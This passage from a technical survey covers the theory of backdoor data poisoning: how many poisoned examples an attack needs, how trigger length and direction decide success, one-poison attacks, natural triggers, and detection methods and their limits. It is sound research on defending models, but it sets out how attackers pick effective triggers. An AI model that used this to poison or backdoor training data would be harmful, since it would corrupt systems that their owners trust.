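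This explains why the required number of poisoned examples doesn't depend on the size of the clean set. Clean examples can rule out other classifiers, but never the backdoored one, which classifies every clean example correctly. For the spam filter, with VC dimension 3 and both ε and δ set to 1%, the formula gives about 760 poisoned emails, times a constant the theorem doesn't specify. Researchers later found that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor language models is also roughly independent of the amount of clean data.

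A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target. Each backdoor needs only slightly more poisoned examples than a single backdoor would, with log(k/δ) in place of log(1/δ).

The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, but far fewer may be enough. In the spam example, a single poisoned email with x₁ = −1 would be enough, because fitting it requires w₃ > 0.2, and any such weight lets all triggered spam through. A poisoned email with x₁ = −0.1 would require only w₃ > 0.02, which might let only the mildest spam through. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one example can be enough for linear models and for a common type of neural network, even if the attacker doesn't know the individual training examples. The proof shows only that the attack is feasible, and the paper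 leaves open whether such an example could get past a filter for outliers.

In the other direction, a capacity of 0 rules out the attack. Suppose an attack succeeded, and consider the set of triggered inputs from outside the target class. If real inputs fell in this set with positive probability, a classifier that labels the set t would get them wrong, and the errors would be detected on a large enough clean set. Real inputs must therefore fall in the set with probability zero. But then h* gives the set one label, the backdoored classifier gives it the other, and both are right on real data. The set is therefore a memorised set, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption.

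### Three classes of classifier

**Linear classifiers on low-dimensional data.** If the data occupy only s of the d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. Each unused direction has a weight that the clean data do not constrain, like w₃ above.

The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed low-dimensional subspace and so makes a good trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger of length 1 works with probability 1 − δ once d is of order s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), reduces this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ² and leaves the theorems otherwise unchanged. With s = 100, γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the required dimension falls from about 92,000 to about 10,500, ignoring constants. The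 trigger's component within the data's subspace has length roughly √(s/d), which must stay below γ so that the trigger doesn't change true labels.

**Linear classifiers on data that fill a convex region.** The capacity is zero when the region is solid, real inputs fall with positive probability in every part of it that has positive volume, and the classifier's boundary passes through the origin. Tilting the boundary by any amount changes the labels in a wedge of the region. Real inputs sometimes fall in that wedge, so the tilted classifier is no longer perfect.

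Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true rule switches label s times, and the learner allows classifiers with up to d switches. The capacity is then at least ⌊(d − s)/2⌋, because reversing the label at one isolated point adds two switches. With s = 3 and d = 10, the learner can memorise three points.

The last example shows that capacity can be positive even when real inputs occur everywhere. But the memorised set in that example is a single point, so the backdoor trigger has to turn every spam message into the same message. The model learns only one exception, which is closer to memorising an example than to learning the general rule that makes backdoors dangerous.

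### Attacks that cost a little clean accuracy

The definition of capacity requires the backdoored classifier to agree with h* on real inputs with probability exactly 1. In practice, attackers can accept a small loss of clean accuracy, as in the first digit experiments, because no owner would notice it.

A small change to the spam example reduces the memorization capacity to zero, so the theorem rules out the attack. Suppose x₃ is a continuous measurement instead of a count. Let x₁ and x₂ be spread evenly between −1 and 1. Let x₃ be spread evenly within 0.001 of zero for 99.9% of emails, and between −6 and 6 for the other 0.1%. The trigger sets x₃ to 5. The capacity is zero because the data now fill a solid box.

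The weights (1, 0, 0.25) still let all triggered spam through. They misclassify about a third of the rare emails and almost none of the common ones, for an overall error of about 0.04%. In practice this is a working backdoor, but the theorem doesn't cover it because no classifier fits both the poison and an unlimited amount of clean data without errors.

Without spare capacity, no available rule fits both the clean and the poisoned emails, so empirical risk minimisation selects the rule with the fewest errors. The true rule gets all m poisoned emails wrong, and the backdoored rule gets about 0.04% of the n clean emails wrong. The backdoored rule therefore makes fewer errors once m exceeds roughly 0.0004n, which is 400 poisoned emails for a million clean ones and 4,000 for ten million. The attacker needs a fixed share of poisoned examples, roughly equal to the share of clean inputs that the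 backdoor gets wrong, whereas with spare capacity a fixed number is enough for any amount of clean data.

A capacity of zero is weaker protection than the theorem seems to imply. It means that collecting more clean data helps against an attacker who can place only a fixed number of examples. But how much data the owner needs depends on how rarely real inputs fall in the region the trigger uses, and a yes-or-no condition on capacity doesn't measure that.

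### From exact minimisation to real training

Empirical risk minimisation is an idealisation that always finds a classifier with the fewest errors, however hard the search. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) instead examines training whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It starts from the idea that planting a backdoor through data amounts to teaching the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples. If the rule for recognising the trigger is computationally too hard to learn, no such training procedure can install it reliably from poisoned data. Someone else with suitable labelled examples could also learn any rule that training can install.

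Spare capacity is not quite sufficient for a backdoor in practice, because a class H may contain a backdoored classifier that no feasible algorithm would find. This makes no difference in the spam example, since the trigger shifts a single number, and the triggers in most experiments are similarly easy to detect.

In practice, training is also more likely to produce some classifiers than others with the same training error. Regularisation, for instance, penalises large weights, even those that the training data would otherwise leave free. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that the success of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the data, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model, as controlled by its training settings. According to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), an empirical study of such learning curves found that more strongly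 regularised classifiers generally resist poisoning better but have slightly lower clean accuracy. Both findings fit the capacity argument, but neither measures memorization capacity. Measuring it for a neural network would require knowing which inputs have probability zero.

The bound on the number of poisoned examples doesn't carry over to neural networks either. Manoj and Blum point out that arguments based on VC dimension don't explain why these networks perform well on new data, so they can't explain how well a network generalises a backdoor.

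The theorem also assumes error-free labels. If 1% of the labels in the clean data are wrong, the true rule no longer has zero training error, and there may be no classifier that fits the whole poisoned set. An attack could still work, but the theorem wouldn't cover it. Label errors also make poison harder to detect, because a good rule gets both mislabelled and poisoned emails wrong.

### Detecting poison with adversarial training

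An owner who knows the set T of possible triggers can use it in training. Adversarial training counts an example as correct only if the model gets it right under every allowed change. The quantity to minimise is the robust loss,

L_T(h, S) = (1/|S|) · Σ max over τ in T of 1[ h(τ(x)) ≠ y ],

where the sum runs over the examples (x, y) in S and the bracket is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 otherwise. A low robust loss on real data is a strong form of correctness, since it covers the worst trigger for each input.

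Poisoned examples make a low robust loss hard to reach. The clean spam (−0.8, 0.3, 0) counts as correct only if the filter also blocks it with the trigger added, as (−0.8, 0.3, 5). The poisoned copy is that same triggered message labeled "not spam", and it counts as correct only if the filter lets it through, so no filter can get both right.

Manoj and Blum turn this into a test. The owner minimises the robust loss on the training set, keeps the classifier if the loss is at most 2ε, and otherwise rejects the data as corrupted. They prove that with enough clean examples, of order (V + log(1/δ))/ε², the owner either gets a classifier that resists every trigger in T or rejects the data. V, the VC dimension of the robust loss, must be finite. The true rule is wrong on every poisoned example and right on every clean one, so its robust loss equals the poisoned share α. Small amounts of poison may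 therefore pass the test, but they do no harm, because a low total loss means few errors on clean examples under any trigger. Large amounts lead to rejection, which protects the owner from the backdoor but also lets an attacker make a dataset unusable.

For linear classifiers, limiting the size of the weights gives a similar test. Suppose the clean data have margin γ, the trigger moves inputs by at most γ, and the learner requires scores of at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other. To fit both a spam message and its triggered copy, the score must change by at least 2 over a distance of at most γ, which requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, while the clean data need only 1/γ. A learner that caps the length at 1/γ will therefore fail to fit a sufficiently poisoned set, and this failure reveals the poison. However, the owner needs to know the clean data's margin to set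 the cap, and has only the poisoned set.

Manoj and Blum tried adversarial training on handwritten digits. The trigger was a faint "X" in the top left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the training defended against all changes of up to that size. These are the results for the target digit zero:

| Poisoned share | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Robust loss on training set, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
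| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0.13 | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 0.24 | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.27 | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 0.41 | 6% |

The success rate without poison was zero, so the lift here equals the success rate. At 30% poison, adversarial training kept the attack success rate between 3% and 6% across all ten target digits.

The robust loss rises about as the theory predicts. A model that is wrong on all the poisoned examples and keeps its 0.09 loss on the rest would have a robust loss of 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.36 in the four poisoned cases. The measured values are within 0.01 of these when up to 20% of the data is poisoned.

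The method is less convincing as a detector. At 5% poison, the robust loss was 0.13 instead of the normal 0.09, but an owner who has never trained on the clean set wouldn't know the normal value. The estimates also have a sampling error of up to about 0.02, because Manoj and Blum computed them from 5,000 training images. They acknowledge that the owner can't certify that the model is robust without clean validation data. In this trial, the protection came mostly from the adversarial training.

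### Filtering poison and learning despite it

Most defences try to find and delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum ask whether a learner could become robust without doing this. They compare two tasks. In backdoor filtering, the algorithm returns a subset of the training data that is clean enough for adversarial training to produce a robust classifier. In robust generalisation, it returns a robust classifier, using any method. They prove that, within limits, an algorithm for either task yields an algorithm for the other.

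If the filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and removes enough poison to make a low robust loss possible, adversarial training on the remaining data gives a robust classifier. The proof holds when up to one third of the data is poisoned.

The reverse direction uses a robust learner as a detector:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
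3. Run each classifier on the half it wasn't trained on, and delete every example whose label it disagrees with.

A robust classifier recognises triggered spam as spam. The poisoned examples are labelled "not spam", so its predictions disagree with their labels. Splitting the data matters because a classifier might have fitted the false labels in the half it was trained on.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 emails are poisoned, and a robust learner errs on 1% of both ordinary and triggered mail. The procedure deletes about 495 of the poisoned emails and about 95 of the 9,500 clean ones. The remaining poisoned emails, about 5, are too few to matter for adversarial training.

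This direction holds when at most one sixth of the data is poisoned. It requires a learner that tolerates twice the actual share, because a random split can put more of the poison in one half. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to their method of proof. The equivalence concerns how much data the tasks need, and it extends to computing time only when the owner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and suitably regular sets of triggers. For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates the minimum.

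The result means that a successful defence could serve as a filter, even if it doesn't filter its own data, so robust learning can't be fundamentally easier than filtering. The result also relies on the poison having false labels. A robust classifier would agree with the labels of clean-label poison, so the procedure would keep it. This is harmless within this framework because the true rule classifies such examples correctly under every trigger in T, so they don't prevent a low robust loss.

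All these defences assume that the owner knows T, the set of triggers that leave true labels unchanged, which already requires substantial knowledge of the true labelling rule. If T omits the attacker's trigger, a low robust loss gives no guarantee against it, and if T includes changes that alter the true label, the loss penalises correct answers. For digits, all faint pixel changes are a reasonable choice of T, and in the trial this set contained the planted "X" by design. The glasses in the face-recognition attack aren't a faint change, so an owner who defended only against faint changes would have no guarantee against them.

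## How the trigger and the data distribution decide the outcome

Memorization capacity only determines whether a backdoor can fit the data perfectly. As the example of the rare emails near the trigger showed, a backdoor's success in practice also depends on how often clean inputs fall where triggered ones do. Wang and colleagues derive bounds on the model's error from this overlap, which depends on the trigger's length and direction and on how the clean data are distributed.

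The poisoned set is the mixture described earlier, in which a share ρ of the examples carries the trigger η and the label t. The model returns a probability instead of a label. For the spam filter, let p(x) be the true probability that email x is spam. The attacker wants the filter to return 0 for emails that carry the trigger.

### What counts as a successful attack

Statistical risk is the expected gap between the model's probabilities and the right ones, averaged over inputs and over random draws of the training set. The poison-trained model has one risk on clean inputs and another on triggered inputs:

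R_clean(S_P) = E[ ℓ( A(S_P)(x), p(x) ) ],

R_trig(S_P) = E[ ℓ( A(S_P)(x + η), 0 ) ],

where ℓ is a loss such as the squared difference. If an email is spam with probability 0.9 and the filter returns 0.7, the squared loss is 0.04. If the same email carries the mark and the filter still returns 0.7, the loss is 0.49, because the attacker wanted 0. A low R_trig is good for the attacker.

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if both risks are of the same order as the clean-trained model's risk on clean inputs. That is, for some constant C and every large enough training set,

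max{ R_clean(S_P), R_trig(S_P) } ≤ C · R_clean(S).

This bound guarantees little about any one model, because C can be any number. For learners that average over nearby examples, a typical risk is n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. With ten features and a million examples, this is 0.1, ignoring constants. C = 10 would then allow a triggered risk ten times as large, which is 1, the worst possible. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* raises the same objection.

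The definition can also be too strict. Suppose a trigger gets the attacker's answer on 99% of inputs however large the training set is, while the clean-trained model's risk falls towards zero. Because the attack still fails on 1% of inputs, the ratio of its risk to the clean-trained model's risk grows without limit. The attack then counts as unsuccessful, even though the owner has a badly backdoored model. So an attack that is unsuccessful in this sense is not evidence of resistance under any of the three definitions given earlier.

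### Upper and lower bounds

One of the two reasons the poison-trained model makes errors is that it has seen only a finite sample of the mixture. This ordinary learning error, R_mix, is the model's excess risk on the mixture compared with the best possible predictor for that mixture. For many standard algorithms, R_mix approaches zero as the sample grows.

The other reason is that some ordinary and marked emails look alike. The training data then contain conflicting answers for the same input, so even a perfect learner of the mixture has to compromise between them, and more data from the same mixture doesn't help.

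To measure the overlap, let H be the probability that a clean input lies more than ‖η‖/4 from the mean of its class, counting only distance along the trigger's direction and taking the larger value of the two classes. For squared loss, the upper bounds are

R_clean(S_P) ≤ (R_mix + K·H)/(1 − ρ),

R_trig(S_P) ≤ (R_mix + K·H)/ρ,

where K depends on the loss. They hold if ‖η‖ ≥ 4·cos θ·D, where D is the distance between the class means and θ is the angle between the trigger and the line from the target class's mean to the other mean. A trigger perpendicular to that line can have any length, while one that pushes inputs away from the target class has to be long.

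The lower bounds have a similar structure:

R_clean(S_P) ≥ K₁·ρ²·G² − K₂·√R_mix,

R_trig(S_P) ≥ K₁·(1 − ρ)²·G² − K₂·√R_mix.

G is the lowest density of clean spam in a small region one trigger-length from the spam mean. If clean spam is common there, neither risk can vanish, no matter how much data the learner has.

The poisoned share ρ, the trigger's length and direction, and the clean distribution determine the outcome. At ρ = 0.5%, the upper bound multiplies the errors by about 1.005 on clean inputs and by 200 on triggered ones, so a small share poses little threat to clean accuracy but also gives the attacker only a weak guarantee that the trigger will work.

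### The best direction and the necessary length

Suppose a trigger has length 8 and the clean data follow a normal distribution in its direction. If their standard deviation in that direction is 2, 32% of them lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length, or 2, from their mean. If the standard deviation is 0.5, only 0.006% do, so the same trigger stands out far more and the learner can treat marked inputs as a separate group.

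For Gaussian data, the best trigger direction is therefore the one in which clean inputs vary least, the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues state that this direction minimises both risks, though their proof only shows that it minimises the bounds on those risks. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove that regularised linear classifiers with squared loss put the most weight along the trigger when it points in this direction. Their result covers data in which the number of features is a fixed multiple of the number of examples, and triggers nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network.

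The necessary length follows from how fast a Gaussian tail shrinks. If σ² is the smallest variance, the overlap H falls roughly as exp(−‖η‖²/(32σ²)). Suppose the clean-trained model's risk falls as n^(−γ). The attack succeeds if the overlap falls at least as fast, and this holds when

‖η‖² ≥ 32·σ²·γ·ln n.

Conversely, Wang and colleagues prove that the attack fails if the squared length stays below a smaller multiple of ln n. They give this multiple as 2σ²γ, but their last step drops the powers in the lower bound for squared loss, and restoring them gives σ²γ/2. The correction doesn't change the rate, but it widens the range of lengths that the theorem does not cover from a factor of four to a factor of eight.

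The required trigger length grows slowly with n because it depends on ln n. From n = 100 to n = 1,000,000, ln n rises from 4.6 to 13.8, so the necessary length grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. With σ² = 1/2 and γ = 1/2, the sufficient length rises from 6.1 to 10.5. The trigger has to grow because the clean-trained model improves with more data and, under this definition, the standard the attacker must meet rises with it. Extra data don't make a given trigger less effective here. The calculation also keeps ρ fixed, so at ρ = 20% the number of poisoned examples rises from 20 to 200,000.

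If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, as with the spam filter's unused weight, H is zero for a trigger of any length along it, and Wang and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small trigger succeeds. They use this result to explain why triggers that people can't see work on images, which often occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

However, an arbitrarily small trigger works only if there is enough training data. For example, a learner might classify a new email by averaging the labels of all training emails within some distance of it. If the trigger is shorter than that distance, ordinary emails outnumber the marked ones in the average, and the mark doesn't change the filter's decision. With more data, the learner can average over a shorter distance, and the backdoor appears once that distance is shorter than the trigger. The theorem avoids this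 problem by assuming that R_mix shrinks as fast as the clean-trained model's risk.

### Stronger triggers in training only

Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, and a longer trigger always improves their bounds. Flynn and colleagues vary the training and test triggers separately. For example, the size of a sticker on a stop sign is limited, but an attacker can make the trigger in the training data as strong as they like. When the test trigger is fixed, attack success first rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger.

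In the spam filter example, fitting a poisoned email with x₁ = −1 takes a weight above 0.2 if five characters were added, but only just above 0.02 if fifty were. Penalising large weights tends to keep the learned weight near that lower value. Five characters at test time then add only about 0.1 to the score, so most marked spam stays blocked.

For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues derive the weight in the trigger's direction as aα/(b + cα²), where α is the trigger's strength during training and a, b and c are positive numbers that don't depend on it. The weight is largest at α = √(b/c) and falls beyond that, so an owner can't assume that the most conspicuous poison is the most dangerous. Clean accuracy rises with α because the poisoned examples become easier to separate and interfere less with the rest.

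### The simulation

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on two Gaussian classes in a plane, with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The variance was 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. They used 100 training examples, ρ = 0.2, triggers of length 1, 3 and 5, and five trigger angles from 0° to 180°, measured from the direction from the target class to the other class. The learner was kernel smoothing, which averages training labels and gives nearer examples more weight. They repeated each experiment 20 times with 1,000 test inputs.

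Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs varied strongly with the angle and was lowest at 90°, the direction of least variance. The error on clean inputs was fairly stable, though higher at small angles.

These results follow the predicted trend, but the vertical direction is also perpendicular to the line between the classes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trigger worked best in that direction because the data vary little along it or because it didn't push inputs towards either class. The upper bounds also don't cover the two smallest angles. They would require a trigger length of at least 24 at 0° and 17 at 45°, and the longest trigger used had length 5.

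Even at 90°, the bounds are too loose to predict the measured errors. For a vertical trigger of length 3, H is about 29%. The loss can't exceed 1, but H/ρ is already 1.4 before adding any learning error.

Wang and colleagues don't subtract the clean baseline, which matters here too. At 180°, a trigger of length 5 moves the average input of the non-target class from −3 to 2, across the boundary at 0. The best possible clean classifier would give the attacker's answer on about 88% of these triggered inputs, compared with 4% for a perpendicular trigger. The perpendicular trigger did best despite its low baseline, so subtracting the baseline would probably widen its lead.

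### The image experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger magnitude on images by putting a small square in the lower right corner of 5% of the training images and varying its pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. Backdoor accuracy in the table is the share of triggered images that the model classifies as the target label.

| Pixel value | Digits: clean accuracy | Digits: backdoor accuracy | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: backdoor accuracy |
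| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

On the digits, brighter squares made better backdoors and did less damage to clean accuracy. The corner is dark in every clean digit, so the data don't vary in that direction, and the theorem guarantees that a square of any brightness will succeed given unlimited data. The faintest square reached only 72%, which doesn't contradict the theorem but shows that it is of little use for predicting results with a training set of ordinary size.

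The CIFAR-10 figures are harder to interpret because the square overwrites pixels, whereas the trigger in the theory adds a fixed vector to the input. If the corner of a photograph is mid-grey, overwriting it with 30 changes the input less than overwriting it with 1, so pixel value doesn't measure trigger length.

The researchers also compared how much four attacks change each dimension of the data, relative to that dimension's standard deviation. WaNet and two adaptive attacks made larger changes in low-variance dimensions than the plain square did. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates changes in those dimensions, so the comparison between attacks is more informative than the trend within each. The comparison describes the triggers and doesn't measure how well the attacks work.

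Wang and colleagues extend the theorem about unused directions to generative models. They backdoored an image generator and a translation model. In the translation model, a trigger word produced the attacker's chosen word in over 96% of cases, and translation quality fell 0.3% on a standard measure. These experiments show that such backdoors are possible, but they don't test the theorem's geometry because they didn't vary the trigger's size or direction.

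### When the poisoned share shrinks to zero

All the success theorems assume a fixed ρ. For an attacker limited to 50 emails, the upper bound on triggered risk becomes uninformative. If R_mix is n^(−1/2), it equals 0.01 at n = 10,000, and dividing by ρ = 50/10,000 = 0.005 gives a bound of 2, which doesn't limit the risk. The attack may still succeed, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether it does. They conjecture that the answer depends on the clean distribution and the learning algorithm.

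The k-nearest neighbours algorithm, for example, labels an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. If k = 101, then 50 poisoned examples can't win a vote by themselves, however far the trigger moves an input from the clean data. In standard theory, k grows with the number of training examples, n, so a fixed number of poisoned examples eventually becomes too small to win.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* studies the extreme case, ρ = 1/n, where only one training example is poisoned. The attacker picks a random direction and makes the poisoned example long enough to outweigh the combined effect of all the clean examples along it. For a linear classifier, the length that guarantees success exceeds n·c·R, where R is the largest length of a clean input and c bounds how closely any clean input aligns with the chosen direction. With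 n = 10,000 and c = 0.1, that is 1,000 times R, though far shorter examples were enough in the paper's experiments. If the clean data have no component along that direction, the necessary length depends only on the strength of regularisation, not on n.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate the whole trade-off between the poisoned share of the training set, ρ, and the trigger's length, ‖η‖, for Gaussian data and very simple models with unlimited training data. In a linear model, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to ρ‖η‖. Adding the trigger moves an input by ‖η‖ in that direction, so its score changes in proportion to ρ‖η‖². To keep the attack equally successful as ρ falls, the trigger's length must grow as ρ^(−1/2).

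Feature learning, which makes neural networks useful, also makes this backdoor easier to plant. Suppose the linear model gains a neuron that squares the input's component along a learned direction. If that direction lines up with the trigger, the neuron detects the trigger, and the change in score grows as ρ‖η‖⁴. The necessary trigger length then grows only as ρ^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as long, while the model with the learned feature needs one about 3.2 times as long.

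The calculation includes the clean baseline, which is how often a model trained without poison gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. This is 6.7% in an example where that model is 93% accurate. As ρ approaches zero, no trigger can make the model give the attacker's answer on more than 98.5% of inputs, with or without the learned feature. The formulas also imply that directions with low variance need shorter triggers, which contradicts the paper's commentary.

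The evidence for the two growth rates covers shares from 1% to 36%. For the image datasets, Seddik and Seddik fitted the simple models to Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances as the images. They also trained neural networks with and without feature learning. The networks that learned features needed a smaller trigger at every share tested.

They present the result as a mechanism for the finding that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples can backdoor language models of different sizes. *SilentCall* (2026) likewise found, in 161 fine-tuning runs, that the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. But the formula doesn't quite explain this, because if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows 10,000-fold, the trigger must still become ten times as long, even with the learned feature. Manoj and Blum's fixed number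 relies on a direction that the clean data leave unused, whereas the Gaussian data in this model vary in every direction.

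## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary feature

Wang and colleagues' bounds depend on how clean inputs vary, which nobody can specify for photographs or text. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the clean data, an owner who has only the training set can't tell a planted trigger from a feature that was there already. Classical statistical methods for removing corrupted data also rely on assumptions about the rest of the data, for instance that extreme values are rare.

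To make their case, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained models towards predicting "cat". Each poisoned picture is fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it isn't clear why a detector should flag it.

An attacker can sometimes change a model's output without touching the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". Most of the deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and adding antlers to pictures of other things makes models more likely to classify them as "deer". *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes an intermediate case, in which objects that already appear together in ImageNet pictures become triggers once someone changes the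 labels.

Two image collections can be identical down to the last pixel even though cat owners really dressed their cats in hats in one and an attacker pasted the hats on in the other. Training on either collection produces the same model, and any detector that is given only the data or the model returns the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. The lift over the clean baseline still differs. It is zero for the first collection, which is itself the clean set, but may be large for the second, whose clean set has no pasted hats. Whether a model has a planted backdoor therefore depends on the history of its training data, which an owner usually doesn't know.

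### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural triggers in 56 ordinary models from the internet, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the prediction on 90% of test samples.

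A resistance test that leaves out the clean baseline would count the patch as a highly successful attack, even though the network was trained on clean data and the lift over that baseline is therefore zero.

Natural triggers cause false alarms in scanners, which search a finished model for small patterns that change its answers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition to identify backdoored models. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. One scanner flagged more than 400 of the clean models when it could look for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels. In a separate ImageNet example, a small patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco made a clean model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

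One remedy is to find the internal units that distinguish the trigger's source class from its target class and compare them with the units that the trigger affects. If the two groups largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural. This removed 78–100% of one scanner's false alarms but raised the rate of missed backdoors by up to 30%. The comparison needs clean samples of every class, and an attacker could presumably evade it by planting a feature that already separates the classes.

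### The limits of a universal detector

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from cases, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector only has to decide whether a dataset contains poison, not which examples are poisoned. It must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that differ by a set amount, where a number β measures how much the two may overlap. If infinitely many different examples are possible and β is above zero, no detector can guarantee better results than random guessing, even if it knows the clean distribution exactly.

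If the number of possible examples is finite but large, say M, then keeping the error rate at α takes at least about

√( β · M · ln(1/(2α)) )

training examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so M is about 10^7,398 and the requirement is around 10^3,699 examples.

The square root comes from how rarely examples repeat. Suppose clean examples are drawn evenly from all M possibilities, while the attacker draws evenly from a secret subset containing a fraction β of them. Every poisoned example could then have been a clean one, so the only clue is that poisoned examples repeat more often. Repeats are rare until the dataset approaches √(βM) examples.

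The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a detector that works well against particular attacks on particular data. If clean and poisoned examples never overlap, an owner who knows the clean distribution can detect the backdoor. The bright pixel in the digit experiments meets these conditions, provided the owner knows that the corner is always dark in clean images. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors need to assume something about the attacker. They also observe that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models and don't report how often the defence raises a false alarm on a clean one.

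### What existing defences assume

Many defences examine a network's internal representation of each training example, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a label. They assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples with the target label form separate clusters in this representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed this for a range of standard attacks and then designed attacks that violate it. They leave the true labels on some triggered training images, so the model can't rely on the trigger alone and the poisoned examples no longer form an obvious cluster. To keep the success rate high, they use a stronger trigger at test time than in training.

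Other defences assume that the trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch. Hats used as triggers don't fit this assumption, and they don't look out of place.

Jin and colleagues assume that poisoned and clean data are incompatible, meaning that training on one doesn't improve performance on the other. They define this formally by training on a random sample of two sets combined and measuring the error on the first set. The second set is incompatible with the first if including it doesn't lower that error. They prove that if a dataset consists of two mutually incompatible parts, the smallest subset that generalises best to itself lies entirely within one part. Their algorithm approximates the search for such subsets by repeatedly training on a sample and keeping the examples with the lowest loss. The subsets then vote on one another, with larger subsets getting more weight because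 the method assumes that most of the data is clean. The method brought the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 tests. Clean-label poison can violate the incompatibility assumption, because correctly labelled pictures may well help a model classify clean ones.

Partition-based certificates guarantee a prediction against a limited number of changed examples. They assume that the clean data has enough features for good accuracy even if we count only those that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many useful features are rare, and say that such certificates can therefore cover only a small amount of poison while keeping accuracy competitive.

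Many defences also assume that the owner has some data known to be clean. *SCR* (2026), a detector, requires a small labelled clean set, although it assumes no knowledge of the trigger, the target or the amount of poison. The owner can use such a set to check whether some features occur in clean data. But if one cat picture in a thousand includes a hat, a few hundred clean pictures will probably contain none, and the owner still won't know whether the hats are legitimate.

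### The strength of a feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, which ties the assumption to the attack's success. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to remove the planted one first.

Their definitions build up as follows:

- A feature φ is a yes-or-no function of the input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains the mark".
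- Its support is the set of training examples for which the answer is yes. For a backdoor, this includes all the poisoned examples.
- Its output function g(k) is the average model output on examples with the feature when exactly k other examples with the feature are in the training data. The average runs over random subsets of the full training set.
- Its strength at k is s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more such example.

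The output here is the margin, which is the model's score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. For a poisoned example with a false label, a large margin means the model confidently predicts the attacker's label.

Suppose the average margin on marked spam is −3 with no marked emails in training, 2 with ten, and 4 with fifty or a hundred. The strength averages 0.5 over the first ten marked emails. It is zero between fifty and a hundred because the model has already learned the backdoor.

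If the support has p examples and each random subset contains a share r of the training set, a subset includes about rp of them. The assumption is that

s_trigger(rp) ≥ s_φ(rp) + δ

for some δ > 0 and every other feature φ with a support of the same size. An effective attack raises g from a low value at k = 0 to a high value at k = p, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. It need not be large at rp, and this gap matters in the experiments. The definition also lets φ be any function at all, so the trigger has to beat every possible group of p examples. A footnote in the paper suggests restricting φ to a class of valid features.

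### Finding the poison with datamodels

An owner can't calculate the trigger's strength directly without knowing which examples carry it. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, which are linear predictions of a training outcome from the list of examples included in training. For each example z, a datamodel has one weight for every training example, and the predicted margin on z is the sum of the weights of those included:

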